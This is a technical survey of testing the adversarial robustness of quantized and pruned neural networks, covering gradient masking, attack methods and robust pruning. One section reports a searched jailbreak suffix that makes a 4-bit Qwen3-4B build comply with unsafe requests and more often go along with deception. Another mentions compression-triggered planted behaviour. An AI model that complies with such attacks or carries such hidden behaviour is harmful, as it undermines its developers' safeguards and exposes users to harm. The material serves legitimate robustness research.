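PGD uses the gradient of the loss to determine how to change each pixel. Software computes this gradient by multiplying the derivatives of the operations between the image and the loss. Suppose one operation rounds an activation to a grid with a step of 0.1. An activation of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and increasing it has no effect on the rounded value until it passes 0.25, where the rounded value jumps to 0.3. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. If every path from the image to the loss passes through such an operation, the whole gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

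Rounded weights don't have this effect, because the weights are constants during an attack on a finished model. The derivative of $\hat{w}x$ with respect to $x$ is $\hat{w}$, however coarse the rounding.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found this difference in practice. They trained classifiers with 1 to 4 bits, rounding either the weights alone or both weights and activations. Under the basic iterative method, which is roughly PGD without the random start, the full-precision network and the network with 1-bit weights both kept 7% accuracy, while the network with 1-bit weights and activations kept 66%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, reduced that 66% to 11%, so most of the apparent robustness was not real. This attack made a smaller total change to the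 image, though it changed individual pixels more.

### Getting a usable gradient

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimate already familiar from quantization-aware training. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

$$y = x + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}\left[\mathrm{Quantize}(x) - x\right].$$

When the model computes its output, the two $x$ terms cancel and the next layer receives the rounded value. When the software computes the gradient, it treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1. For example, if the activation is 0.234, the bracket is -0.034, so the next layer receives 0.2, but the gradient passes back as if there had been no rounding.

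This is a special case of an attack from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The tester runs the real model on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome operation with a similar smooth function only on the backward pass. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to use the real operation: when Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

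Many builds of language models round only the weights, so a gradient exists, but the fast integer routines that run these builds can't compute it. The tester can make a differentiable copy by rounding the weights exactly as the build does, converting them back to floating point and loading them into an ordinary version of the network. If the build also rounds activations, the copy needs straight-through rounding in the same places.

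In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) used a copy of a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B to search for attacks, after confirming that the copy's weights matched the build's bit for bit. They then measured the results on the real build.

That last step matters because a copy and a build can still disagree. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) measured this disagreement for two small networks that use EEG signals (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to infer which of four movements a person is imagining. They attacked a differentiable 8-bit simulation of each network, then ran the same attacked inputs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded systems. The two versions gave the same prediction for 97.8% of attacked inputs in one network and 95.0% in the other, and robust accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point. The deployed version used 32-bit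 arithmetic for operations that couldn't run in 8 bits, so the study tested one common kind of deployment, not integer-only arithmetic.

### Warning signs

A usable gradient can still lead nowhere, and the attack's output alone won't reveal it. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
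- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random search within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the limit substantially doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, an attacker with more information or more freedom does no better, or even worse, which suggests that the search failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

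An appendix to *Defensive Quantization* shows the black-box sign in a quantized network. Another group had reported that rounding activations after a Tanh function made adversarially trained networks much more robust. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit quantization and added a network that used ReLU6 instead of Tanh. For the black-box test, they created adversarial images on a separately trained network.

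| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, 2-bit | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6, 2-bit | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The Tanh network appears to gain 20 points over full precision under the white-box attack, but it loses 4 under the black-box attack. A white-box attacker could have used the same black-box images, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be above 61.57%. Lin and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the Tanh function, which becomes almost flat for large inputs. The ReLU6 network had just as few bits and showed neither masking nor a gain in robustness.

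Hardening can cause masking too. In the same appendix, a network trained on one-step attacks kept 94% accuracy when attacked in one step, but did much worse against attack images made on another network. Adding a random move before the step removed the problem. One-step attacks are tempting because adversarial training needs less computation with them, but a developer who retrains with them should run the black-box test afterwards.

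Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test for gradient masking, although some masked models show none of them. Gupta and Ajanthan's 1-bit network passed one check, since raising the limit on input changes made the attack more successful. It failed two others because extra steps did not improve the attack, and attacks built on the full-precision network worked better than attacks built on the 1-bit network itself.

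### More steps, more restarts and a different loss

The check that takes the least compute is to run the same attack with more steps and more random starting points. Rehman and Shafique tried 10, 20 and 50 steps in a pilot and measured 37.36% robust accuracy each time, so they settled on 20. But in Gupta and Ajanthan's 1-bit network, 20 restarts lowered robust accuracy from 26.98% to 17.91%, and in a second 1-bit network from 47.32% to 38.49%. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the search hasn't finished, but no practical number of restarts would have lowered it to zero in these networks.

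The remaining fault lay in the loss. A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If the attack first multiplies every logit by a positive number $\beta$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \beta\,(p_\beta - y)^{\top} J,$$

where $p_\beta$ is the vector of probabilities after scaling, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ describes how each logit responds to each pixel. Ordinary PGD uses $\beta = 1$. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 120. The rival's probability is then about $10^{-52}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, and the software stores zero. The difference $p_\beta - y$ is now exactly zero and the gradient vanishes, even if nothing in the network blocks it. With $\beta = 0.05$ the lead shrinks to 6, the rival's probability rises to about 0.25%, and the gradient returns.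 Scaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so the attack is still against the same classifier.

A poorly chosen scale $\beta$ can make the modified attack much weaker than ordinary PGD. On an adversarially trained full-precision network, robust accuracy was 61.27% under the modified attack with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, compared with 48.73% under PGD. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore calculate the scale from the network's derivatives.

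Their results qualify the 2019 finding that rounding weights doesn't harm gradients. Weight rounding doesn't set any derivative to zero, but it can produce a network with logits so extreme that the loss stops responding to changes in the input. Bernhard and colleagues may have seen no masking with 1-bit weights because they left the first and last layers unrounded, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer. Gupta and Ajanthan also saw no masking in larger networks whose first and last layers stayed in floating point.

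Full-precision models can have the same fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ordinary ballot-reading networks to the limits of floating-point numbers, and overcomes them with a modified loss. A developer should therefore run these checks on the full-precision model too, or the comparison may overstate or understate the compressed model's relative robustness.

The table gives robust accuracy for four of Gupta and Ajanthan's networks, all with the same architecture. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss subtracts the largest other logit from the correct class's logit and divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss.

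| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, usual loss | 0.00% | 26.98% | 8.57% | 41.34% |
| PGD, DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.57% | 41.42% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.32% | 40.85% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 0.55% | 0.41% | 21.45% | 46.67% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% | 40.67% |

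Changing the loss eliminates the apparent robustness of the 1-bit weights. The adversarially trained network keeps about 41% accuracy under all the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that its robustness is mostly real. It is still less robust than its adversarially trained full-precision counterpart, which keeps about 47% under the strongest attack.

### Attacks that need no gradient

If changing the loss doesn't help, the tester can try attacks that use only the model's outputs. These attacks don't all avoid the problem. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) estimates a slope by moving one pixel slightly up and down and comparing the results:

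$$g'(x)_i \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ selects pixel $i$ and $h$ is a small distance. Apply this directly to the rounded activation from earlier, with $h = 0.001$. At 0.234 both neighbouring values round to 0.2, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.2495 one rounds to 0.2 and the other to 0.3, and the estimate is 50. Without the rounding, the slope would be 1 in both places.

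Bernhard and colleagues found that ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% on the full-precision network and on every network where only the weights were rounded. On the network with 2-bit weights and activations, ZOO left accuracy at 83%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack with straight-through gradients reduced it to 6%. SPSA, another gradient-free attack, changes all the pixels at random and estimates the slope from the overall effect. It reduced accuracy on the same 2-bit network to 0%.

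Square Attack adds random square patches to the image and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. It is a useful independent check because it doesn't estimate slopes, but in the table above, it left 21.45% accuracy in a network whose real accuracy under attack was close to zero.

### What AutoAttack combines

Since each attack has its own blind spots, testers commonly run several and count an image as robust only if the classifier survives them all. AutoAttack packages four:

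- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes;
- Square Attack.

A model can look robust to a single PGD run only because the loss, step size or starting points were unsuitable. Some papers on robust pruning have overestimated their results because their attacks were weak. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, which testers often set badly. It keeps the current step size if the loss rose in at least 75% of recent iterations and otherwise halves it (Costa and Pinto, 2024, *David and Goliath*).

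AutoAttack includes the change of loss and the gradient-free check, but three of its four attacks still need usable gradients. If a build's gradients are badly masked, the result may depend on Square Attack alone.

### Attacks transferred from the original

A developer who compresses a model can always get gradients from the original. They can create attacks on the original and then try them on the compressed model, without having to compute gradients through any rounding.

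Costa and Pinto tested this on models for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. They made no direct white-box attacks on the 8-bit models these devices use because they considered exact gradients impossible to compute for that format, though Athalye and colleagues' results suggest that an approximate gradient would often have been enough. One 8-bit image classifier had a clean accuracy of 87.5%. Running Square Attack directly on it lowered accuracy to 82.3%, and running ZOO directly had no effect because it failed to change the images at all. Transferring images from attacks on the original model lowered accuracy further, to 29.9% with Square Attack and 9.8% with AutoAttack.

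Rehman and Shafique define a measure that makes such failures easy to spot. Their transfer efficiency divides the accuracy that a model loses to transferred attacks by the accuracy it loses to direct ones:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{a_0 - a_T}{a_0 - a_D}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on clean inputs, $a_T$ its accuracy under transferred attacks and $a_D$ its accuracy under direct attacks. A value of 1 means the two attacks do equal damage. Direct attacks should do at least as much damage as transferred ones, so a value clearly above 1 suggests the direct attack is failing. For Costa and Pinto's classifier under Square Attack, the ratio is $(87.5 - 29.9)/(87.5 - 82.3)$, or about 11, and for the Tanh network it is about 1.9.

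In the EEG study, the 8-bit builds passed. One network's build had 22.57% accuracy under direct PGD and 22.78% under attacks from the original, a transfer efficiency of 0.994. The gradients of the original and the build had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. At this precision, rounding neither protected the network nor hid its weaknesses.

Pruning half the weights kept robust accuracy under direct attack within a point of the original's, but the gradients diverged (cosine similarity 0.92). Transfer efficiency fell to 0.963, and to 0.897 in the second network. A developer who tested these pruned builds only with attacks made for the original would overestimate their robustness by one to two points. Pruning 70% of the weights left accuracy at 25.96% before any attack, close to the 25% that guessing among four answers would score, so the attack could lower it only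 slightly, to 24.01%.

Transfer also depends heavily on the attack. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the 8-bit classifier kept 78.4% accuracy on images from DeepFool but only 9.8% on images from AutoAttack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the original model, so a small shift in the decision boundary is enough to undo it. A tester should therefore transfer attacks that push well past the boundary. In Costa and Pinto's experiments, every white-box attack from the original did less damage to the 8-bit build than to the original, although Huang and colleagues state that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized models than against dense ones.

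Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust because their inputs lie further from the boundary. Some of their black-box attacks needed much larger changes to fool the 8-bit builds, but an attack that searches badly also ends up with larger changes, so this evidence doesn't distinguish real robustness from masking. They also report that the gradients of the original and the build were unrelated in two of three models, with a cosine similarity of 0 even at 16 bits. That is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's near-perfect transfer to one of those 16-bit builds, which kept 8.0% accuracy compared with the original's 7.1%.

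### Searching for disagreements

Attacks transferred from the original model reveal weaknesses that the compressed model shares with it, but they can miss inputs on which only the compressed model fails. *Spear* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to find these inputs.

Spear trains a neural network to make small changes to images. The network is rewarded when the original model and the compressed build agree on the clean image but disagree on the changed one. The training compares both their predicted labels and their full sets of probabilities. A second network is trained to tell clean images from changed ones, which pushes the attacking network to keep its changes small.

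Yu and colleagues tested pruned and quantized models on large image collections. In classification, Spear lowered the compressed models' accuracy at least as much as standard attacks did, while barely affecting the originals. They also tested object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, and scored them by average precision from 0 to 100. At the smallest attack strength, PGD reduced an 8-bit detector's score to 42.0 and Spear reduced it to 39.5. At the largest, the scores were 35.6 and 33.1. Spear's advantage over PGD was consistent but modest. Removing parts of the training objective showed that the most important part increases the difference between the original and compressed models' probabilities on changed images.

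If the original model fails on every attacked image, a compressed build that fails in the same way agrees with it perfectly, so disagreement alone doesn't measure robustness. Spear helps find the failures that compression has added, but a developer still needs ordinary attacks to find the total.

Another reason to test the compressed build itself is that an attacker could plant harmful behaviour that appears only after compression. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to counter this threat.

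### Uneven changes in Qwen3

*Jagged Robustness* applies the search for disagreements to a language model. Agnihotri and colleagues first ran ordinary benchmarks on Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and on three compressed versions, using 300 prompts per benchmark and a language model as judge. They use "jagged robustness" to mean that quantization preserves some abilities and safeguards better than others.

They give no confidence intervals and used a single random seed, which they acknowledge makes small differences hard to tell from noise. The last column below gives an approximate 95% interval for the 4-bit change, calculated from the published rates by treating the two sets of replies as independent samples.

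| Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 | INT4 change, interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows clear instructions | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% | -7.0 to +5.0 |
| Handles real users' requests | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% | -16.1 to -0.6 |
| Goes along with deception | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% | +3.1 to +18.9 |
| Fulfils unsafe requests | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% | -1.6 to +10.3 |

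The rise in deception is the clearest change, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.007. Holm's correction for the table's 12 comparisons with the 16-bit model raises the p-value to 0.08. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it needs the prompt-by-prompt counts. In such a test, the net rise of 33 prompts would remain significant after correction unless about 40% of the labels had changed. Churn in the 4-bit studies described earlier was well below that, so the effect is probably real. The increase in unsafe compliance could easily be due to chance.

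The claim that the damage is uneven is harder to support than any single change. The deception rate rose by 11.0 points and unsafe compliance by 4.3, but the 6.7-point difference between them is only about 1.3 standard errors. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that subtle or vague tasks suffer more than explicit ones, which fits the pattern in the table, but four benchmarks on one model can't establish it. Their multiple-choice tests gave no clear evidence of unevenness either.

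A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows how a damaged build can look like an unsafe one. At 4 bits, its rate of fulfilling unsafe requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56%. Over the same 450 prompts, the share of replies that a repetition check marked as incoherent rose from 3.11% to 42%. Since 77.56% and 42% add up to more than 100%, at least 88 replies, nearly a fifth of the total, counted as both incoherent and compliant. A repetitive reply can still contain something harmful, but much of the apparent rise may be useless text. Developers should check that a build still writes coherently before attacking it.

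Agnihotri and colleagues then looked for a single piece of added text that would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with unsafe requests while the 16-bit model refused. They built it with 24 prompts and tested it on 426 others, using a different judge from the one in the benchmarks.

| Prompts | Added text | 16-bit complied | 4-bit complied | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 used in the search | No | 33.33% | 29.17% | -4.17 |
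| 24 used in the search | Yes | 20.83% | 45.83% | +25.00 |
| 426 held out | No | 35.92% | 44.13% | +8.22 |
| 426 held out | Yes | 32.63% | 46.24% | +13.62 |

On the prompts used in the search, the gap reached 25 points. On the held-out prompts it grew from 8.22 to 13.62 points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often. The 4-bit build complied with only nine more of the 426 prompts. An attack can overfit its training prompts, just as a defence can, so a developer who reports the attack's success on those prompts will overstate the danger.

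The choice of judge made an even larger difference. With the added text, the 4-bit model's rate on held-out replies was 46.24% under the model judge, but 80.05% when Agnihotri and colleagues counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliant. Many replies opened as if to comply but contained nothing harmful. The experiment shows that an attacker can widen the gap between an unmodified model and its compressed build by changing only the prompt, though so far only slightly and in one model.

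## Adjusting pruning and adversarial training together

With a reliable attack, a developer can measure how much robustness a model lost to pruning and try to restore it. The settings to adjust include which weights to remove, how many to take from each layer, and when to prune in relation to adversarial training. Tuning pruning and adversarial training separately can waste effort, because adversarial training changes which weights matter and pruning changes which attacks succeed.

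### Pruning after, before or during training

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning image classifiers while keeping them robust, and sorted them by when they prune.

Fifteen methods prune after training. The developer adversarially trains the full network, removes some of its weights, and fine-tunes the rest, usually on adversarial examples again. This order suits a repeated cycle because every round can start from the same trained, unpruned network.

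Six methods prune before the main training. The developer uses a preliminary run to find a small subnetwork, resets its weights, usually to their original random values, and then trains it adversarially. These methods are based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks contain small subnetworks that, trained alone, can perform as well as the full network.

The other five prune during adversarial training, removing some connections and restoring others as the weights change. One run produces both the mask and the weights. However, pruning before or during training makes each round of the cycle compute-intensive, because changing the sparsity requires a new training run.

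Whatever the order, the goal is a mask that keeps the loss low under attack:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \lVert m \rVert_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

Ordinary pruning uses the loss on clean images. Here the change $\delta_i$ is an attack on the pruned network, so every new mask requires a new attack. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero without using this objective.

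### Learning which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, give every weight an importance score and train the scores against attacks:

1. Adversarially train the full network.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to the weight itself.
3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores. On each pass, switch off all but the weights with the largest scores (ignoring the sign), attack this reduced network with PGD, and use the gradient of the loss to adjust all the scores.
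4. Keep the weights with the largest scores and remove the rest for good.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights on adversarial examples, starting from their trained values.

The cut-off between kept and removed weights has zero gradient, as rounding does, so HYDRA trains each weight's score with a straight-through estimate. The scores of removed weights therefore keep changing, and a weight can return if restoring it would reduce the loss under attack.

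The starting scores in step 2 are

$$s^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}}} \cdot \frac{\theta}{\max|\theta|},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer and the maximum runs over the layer's weights. In a layer with 576 inputs per unit and a largest weight of 0.5, a weight of 0.25 starts at about 0.051. HYDRA ranks weights within each layer, so its first mask is the one magnitude pruning would choose, and training improves on it from there.

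That starting point matters a lot. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The unpruned network scored 51.9%.

| Method | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 44.8 to 45.2% | 36.4 to 36.8% |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7% | 34.1% |
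| Compact network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 24.6% |

With random starting scores, HYDRA did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity. With scaled starting scores, it beat magnitude pruning at both sparsity levels, and ordinary accuracy improved too. The procedure took about 1.1 times as much computation as magnitude pruning, because training the scores needed only 20 passes through the data, while the original training and the fine-tuning took 100 each.

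Sehwag and colleagues also pruned a network that had been trained without adversarial examples and had a robust accuracy of 0%. HYDRA used the adversarial loss to choose which half of the weights to keep and left their values unchanged, which raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. Choosing which weights to remove can thus act as a form of adversarial training, at least when the network has many weights to choose from.

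Quantizing HYDRA's networks to 8 bits after pruning reduced their robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even at 99% sparsity. A developer who plans to stop at 8 bits can probably tune the pruning first and quantize at the end. The experiment doesn't show whether this also works at 4 bits, where rounding errors are much larger.

### Choosing the sparsity of each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which can be a poor way to spend a limited budget. Take a network with one layer of 1 million weights and another of 9 million. Removing 90% overall leaves 1 million weights, and the developer can divide them in many ways:

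| Split | Kept in the small layer | Kept in the large layer | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100,000 (90% removed) | 900,000 (90% removed) | 1,000,000 |
| Half of the small layer | 500,000 (50% removed) | 500,000 (94.4% removed) | 1,000,000 |

The second split gives the small layer five times as many weights, while the large layer's sparsity rises by only 4.4 points. This is a good exchange if the small layer is a bottleneck for information. The two networks store the same number of weights but may run at different speeds. In a convolutional network, the small layers often come early and apply each weight at many positions in the image, so keeping a weight there adds more arithmetic than keeping one in a large layer.

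HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2023) present in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, learns the split and the importance scores together. In outline it solves

$$\min_{r,\,S} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot M(r,S),\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) \; + \; \gamma\, P(r).$$

Here $r$ contains a quota for each layer, $S$ contains the importance scores, and $M(r,S)$ is the mask they produce. The penalty $P$ grows when the network is larger than the target, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

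HARP starts from a trained network. It builds a mask by keeping the highest-scoring weights in each layer, up to that layer's quota, then attacks the masked network and uses the gradient to update both the scores and the quotas. In the example, the small layer's quota would grow if keeping more of its weights reduced the adversarial loss by more than removing weights from the large layer raised it. HARP increases $\gamma$ in steps, so the adversarial loss has more influence early in the search and the size limit has more later. HARP then fine-tunes the network adversarially, as HYDRA does.

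LAMP (layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning) chooses a split without any training. It sorts a layer's weights from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and gives weight $w_u$ the score

$$\frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} w_v^2}.$$

LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all the larger ones in its layer. For three weights of 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 1. LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Small layers have fewer terms in the sum, so their weights tend to score higher and LAMP keeps a larger share of them. The largest weight in every layer scores exactly 1, which stops LAMP from deleting an entire layer.

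### Pruning and regrowing during training

FlyingBird keeps the network sparse throughout adversarial training but changes which connections are active. At intervals, it removes the active weights closest to zero and restores the same number of inactive connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. An inactive weight is zero but still has a gradient, which measures how quickly the adversarial loss would change if the weight moved away from zero.

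Suppose a network has 10 million possible connections and 1 million active ones. One update might remove the 50,000 smallest active weights and restore 50,000 connections elsewhere. Total sparsity stays at 90%, but the restored connections can be in different layers from the removed ones, so the share of active connections in each layer can adapt during training.

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested FlyingBird on WideResNet-34-10, a large classifier, with CIFAR-10. The dense network's robust accuracy peaked at 54.73% during training. FlyingBird reached 55.34% at 80% sparsity and 54.27% at 90%, so removing nine-tenths of the weights lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

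### Retesting the methods with stronger attacks

Papers on robust pruning have used different networks, training data and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. In the 2025 version of their benchmark, Piras and colleagues retrained and retested the 11 methods whose code they could run. They used ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks and two image collections, and attacked every model with AutoAttack at a maximum change of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for selected methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Methods that prune before or during training have no separate unpruned model in the benchmark.

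| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
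| Magnitude alone | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |

At 99% sparsity, HARP kept one weight in a hundred and lost only 4 points compared with its original model, while HYDRA lost 8. At 90% sparsity, HARP lost slightly more than HYDRA (4.1 points against 3.6) but still finished ahead because it started from a stronger original. A developer who compares only final scores may therefore credit the pruning method for an advantage that came from better initial training.

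PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the outputs of the original robust network, which avoids the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. In this test, it worked about as well as HARP at 90% sparsity but failed badly at 99%.

Piras and colleagues suggest that HARP and FlyingBird perform best because they optimize the sparsity of each layer. Their scores alone can't prove this because the methods differ from the others in several ways, but the LAMP comparison changes only how sparsity is divided among layers. With LAMP, magnitude pruning gained 2.5 points at 90% sparsity and 6.9 at 99% on ResNet-18, and between 4.6 and 5.6 points on VGG-16. At 99%, it outperformed several more complicated methods, including PwoA and MAD. LAMP adds almost no computation, so a developer should try it before using learned scores and treat it as the baseline for anything more elaborate. Few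 of the surveyed papers had compared their methods even with plain magnitude pruning.

The paper's claim that HARP and FlyingBird consistently do best is a little too strong. On VGG-16, HYDRA beat HARP at 90% and 95% sparsity. At 99%, HARP and FlyingBird were the only unstructured methods above 40% on either network.

Some scores may also understate how well the original methods perform. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for MAD and another method, RST, falling short by about 5 and 15 points. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, FlyingBird's robust accuracy with ResNet-18 rose from 39.81% at 90% sparsity to 47.43% at 95%. Removing more weights is unlikely to have caused such a gain, so separate training runs may well differ by several points.

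Earlier papers had also overestimated robustness. Only 9 of the 26 had used AutoAttack, and some of those still relied on PGD for most of their results. Where Piras and colleagues could compare a published PGD figure with their own AutoAttack figure at the same or a similar sparsity, the published figure was 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. Retraining the models could explain part of the difference. But the gaps are larger than many of the differences between methods, so a developer who relied on the published figures could easily have chosen the wrong method.

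### Repeated pruning and larger perturbations

A developer can prune a model to 90% sparsity in one step or in several smaller steps, fine-tuning after each. Several of the surveyed papers compared the two approaches and found negligible differences. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, HYDRA with one step also clearly beat magnitude pruning with 20 steps. Repetition alone therefore seems to add little for classifiers. If a hardening cycle works better than a single pass, it is probably because developers can use measurements from one round to improve the settings in the next.

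The choice of perturbation size can determine which method is most robust. Piras and colleagues tested FlyingBird, HARP and HYDRA with an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, then plotted robust accuracy at every perturbation size. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones. FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the standard value in such tests.

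A developer who compares builds only at 8/255 would choose FlyingBird, even if real attackers could make larger changes. Before testing begins, the developer should use the threat model to set the range of attack sizes, then measure robustness across that range.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Full adversarial training for every build would make most cycles too slow. Thorsteinsson and colleagues instead trained the network normally, compressed it, and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for three passes through the data, compared with 20 for their full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while fine-tuning took about 14 minutes for an uncompressed network and about 10 for a compressed one. At that rate, ten compressed builds would take under two hours instead of nearly twenty.

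The adversarially fine-tuned models came within about 5% of the robust accuracy of fully adversarially trained networks. For example, a vision transformer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had 21.96% robust accuracy after the researchers pruned 80% of its structure and fine-tuned it on clean images. Adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 74.08%, compared with 77.06% for full adversarial training without pruning.

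Adversarially training the original network before pruning made little difference after this fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the pruned network reached 57.13% when the original was trained adversarially and 56.99% when it was trained normally.

But some of the fully trained networks were weak, so matching them was easy. The WideResNet on CIFAR-10 had only 16 to 20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on which of the paper's tables is used, while Piras and colleagues measured more than 40% for most of their unpruned and pruned networks. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the fully trained WideResNet scored 3.09% and the pruned, briefly fine-tuned one 11.88%. Pruning is unlikely to explain such a large gain, and the full training had probably not gone well. The evidence supports using brief fine-tuning to compare candidate settings with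 little compute, but the developer should still give the chosen build a full adversarial fine-tuning and compare it with a strong baseline.

### How far compactness and robustness conflict

Robust classifiers need more complicated boundaries between classes, because each image must keep its label throughout a region around it. Fewer weights make such boundaries harder to represent. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) study structured compressibility, in which a few neurons or directions in a layer account for most of its output and the rest can be removed with little loss. They prove that this concentration can also create a few highly sensitive directions, which an attacker can exploit.

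Suppose a linear layer stretches its input along 100 independent directions, and the squares of the stretching factors add up to 100. If the layer treats all directions equally, each factor is 1. If nearly all the stretching is in one direction, that factor is close to 10, and a small change to the input in that direction grows about tenfold. A developer could compress the layer in the second case to one direction with almost no loss, but it would also be easier to attack.

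Barsbey and colleagues found these weaknesses regardless of how the network had become compressible, and the weaknesses persisted under adversarial training. Better fine-tuning may therefore reduce the damage without removing its cause.

That result doesn't rule out networks that are both sparse and robust. It concerns whole neurons and directions, while HARP and FlyingBird got their best results by removing scattered weights. Removing whole filters usually lowers robust accuracy more, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the method. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA. In the benchmark, TwinRep, which prunes during training, kept 44.30% on ResNet-18 with 90% of the filters removed, compared with 45.58% with 50% removed.

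It also depends on how much spare capacity the network has for its task. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points in a very wide network and by 1 to 2 points in a narrower version of the same design. On ImageNet, HARP's robust accuracy fell from 23.35% at 90% sparsity to 12.56% at 99%, although the same increase in sparsity did not reduce it on CIFAR-10. So when pruning removes scattered weights, the conflict is mild until the network starts to run out of capacity. The conflict can begin much earlier when pruning removes whole filters, which is the most reliable way to make a pruned network run faster on ordinary hardware.

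### Protecting refusals while pruning a language model

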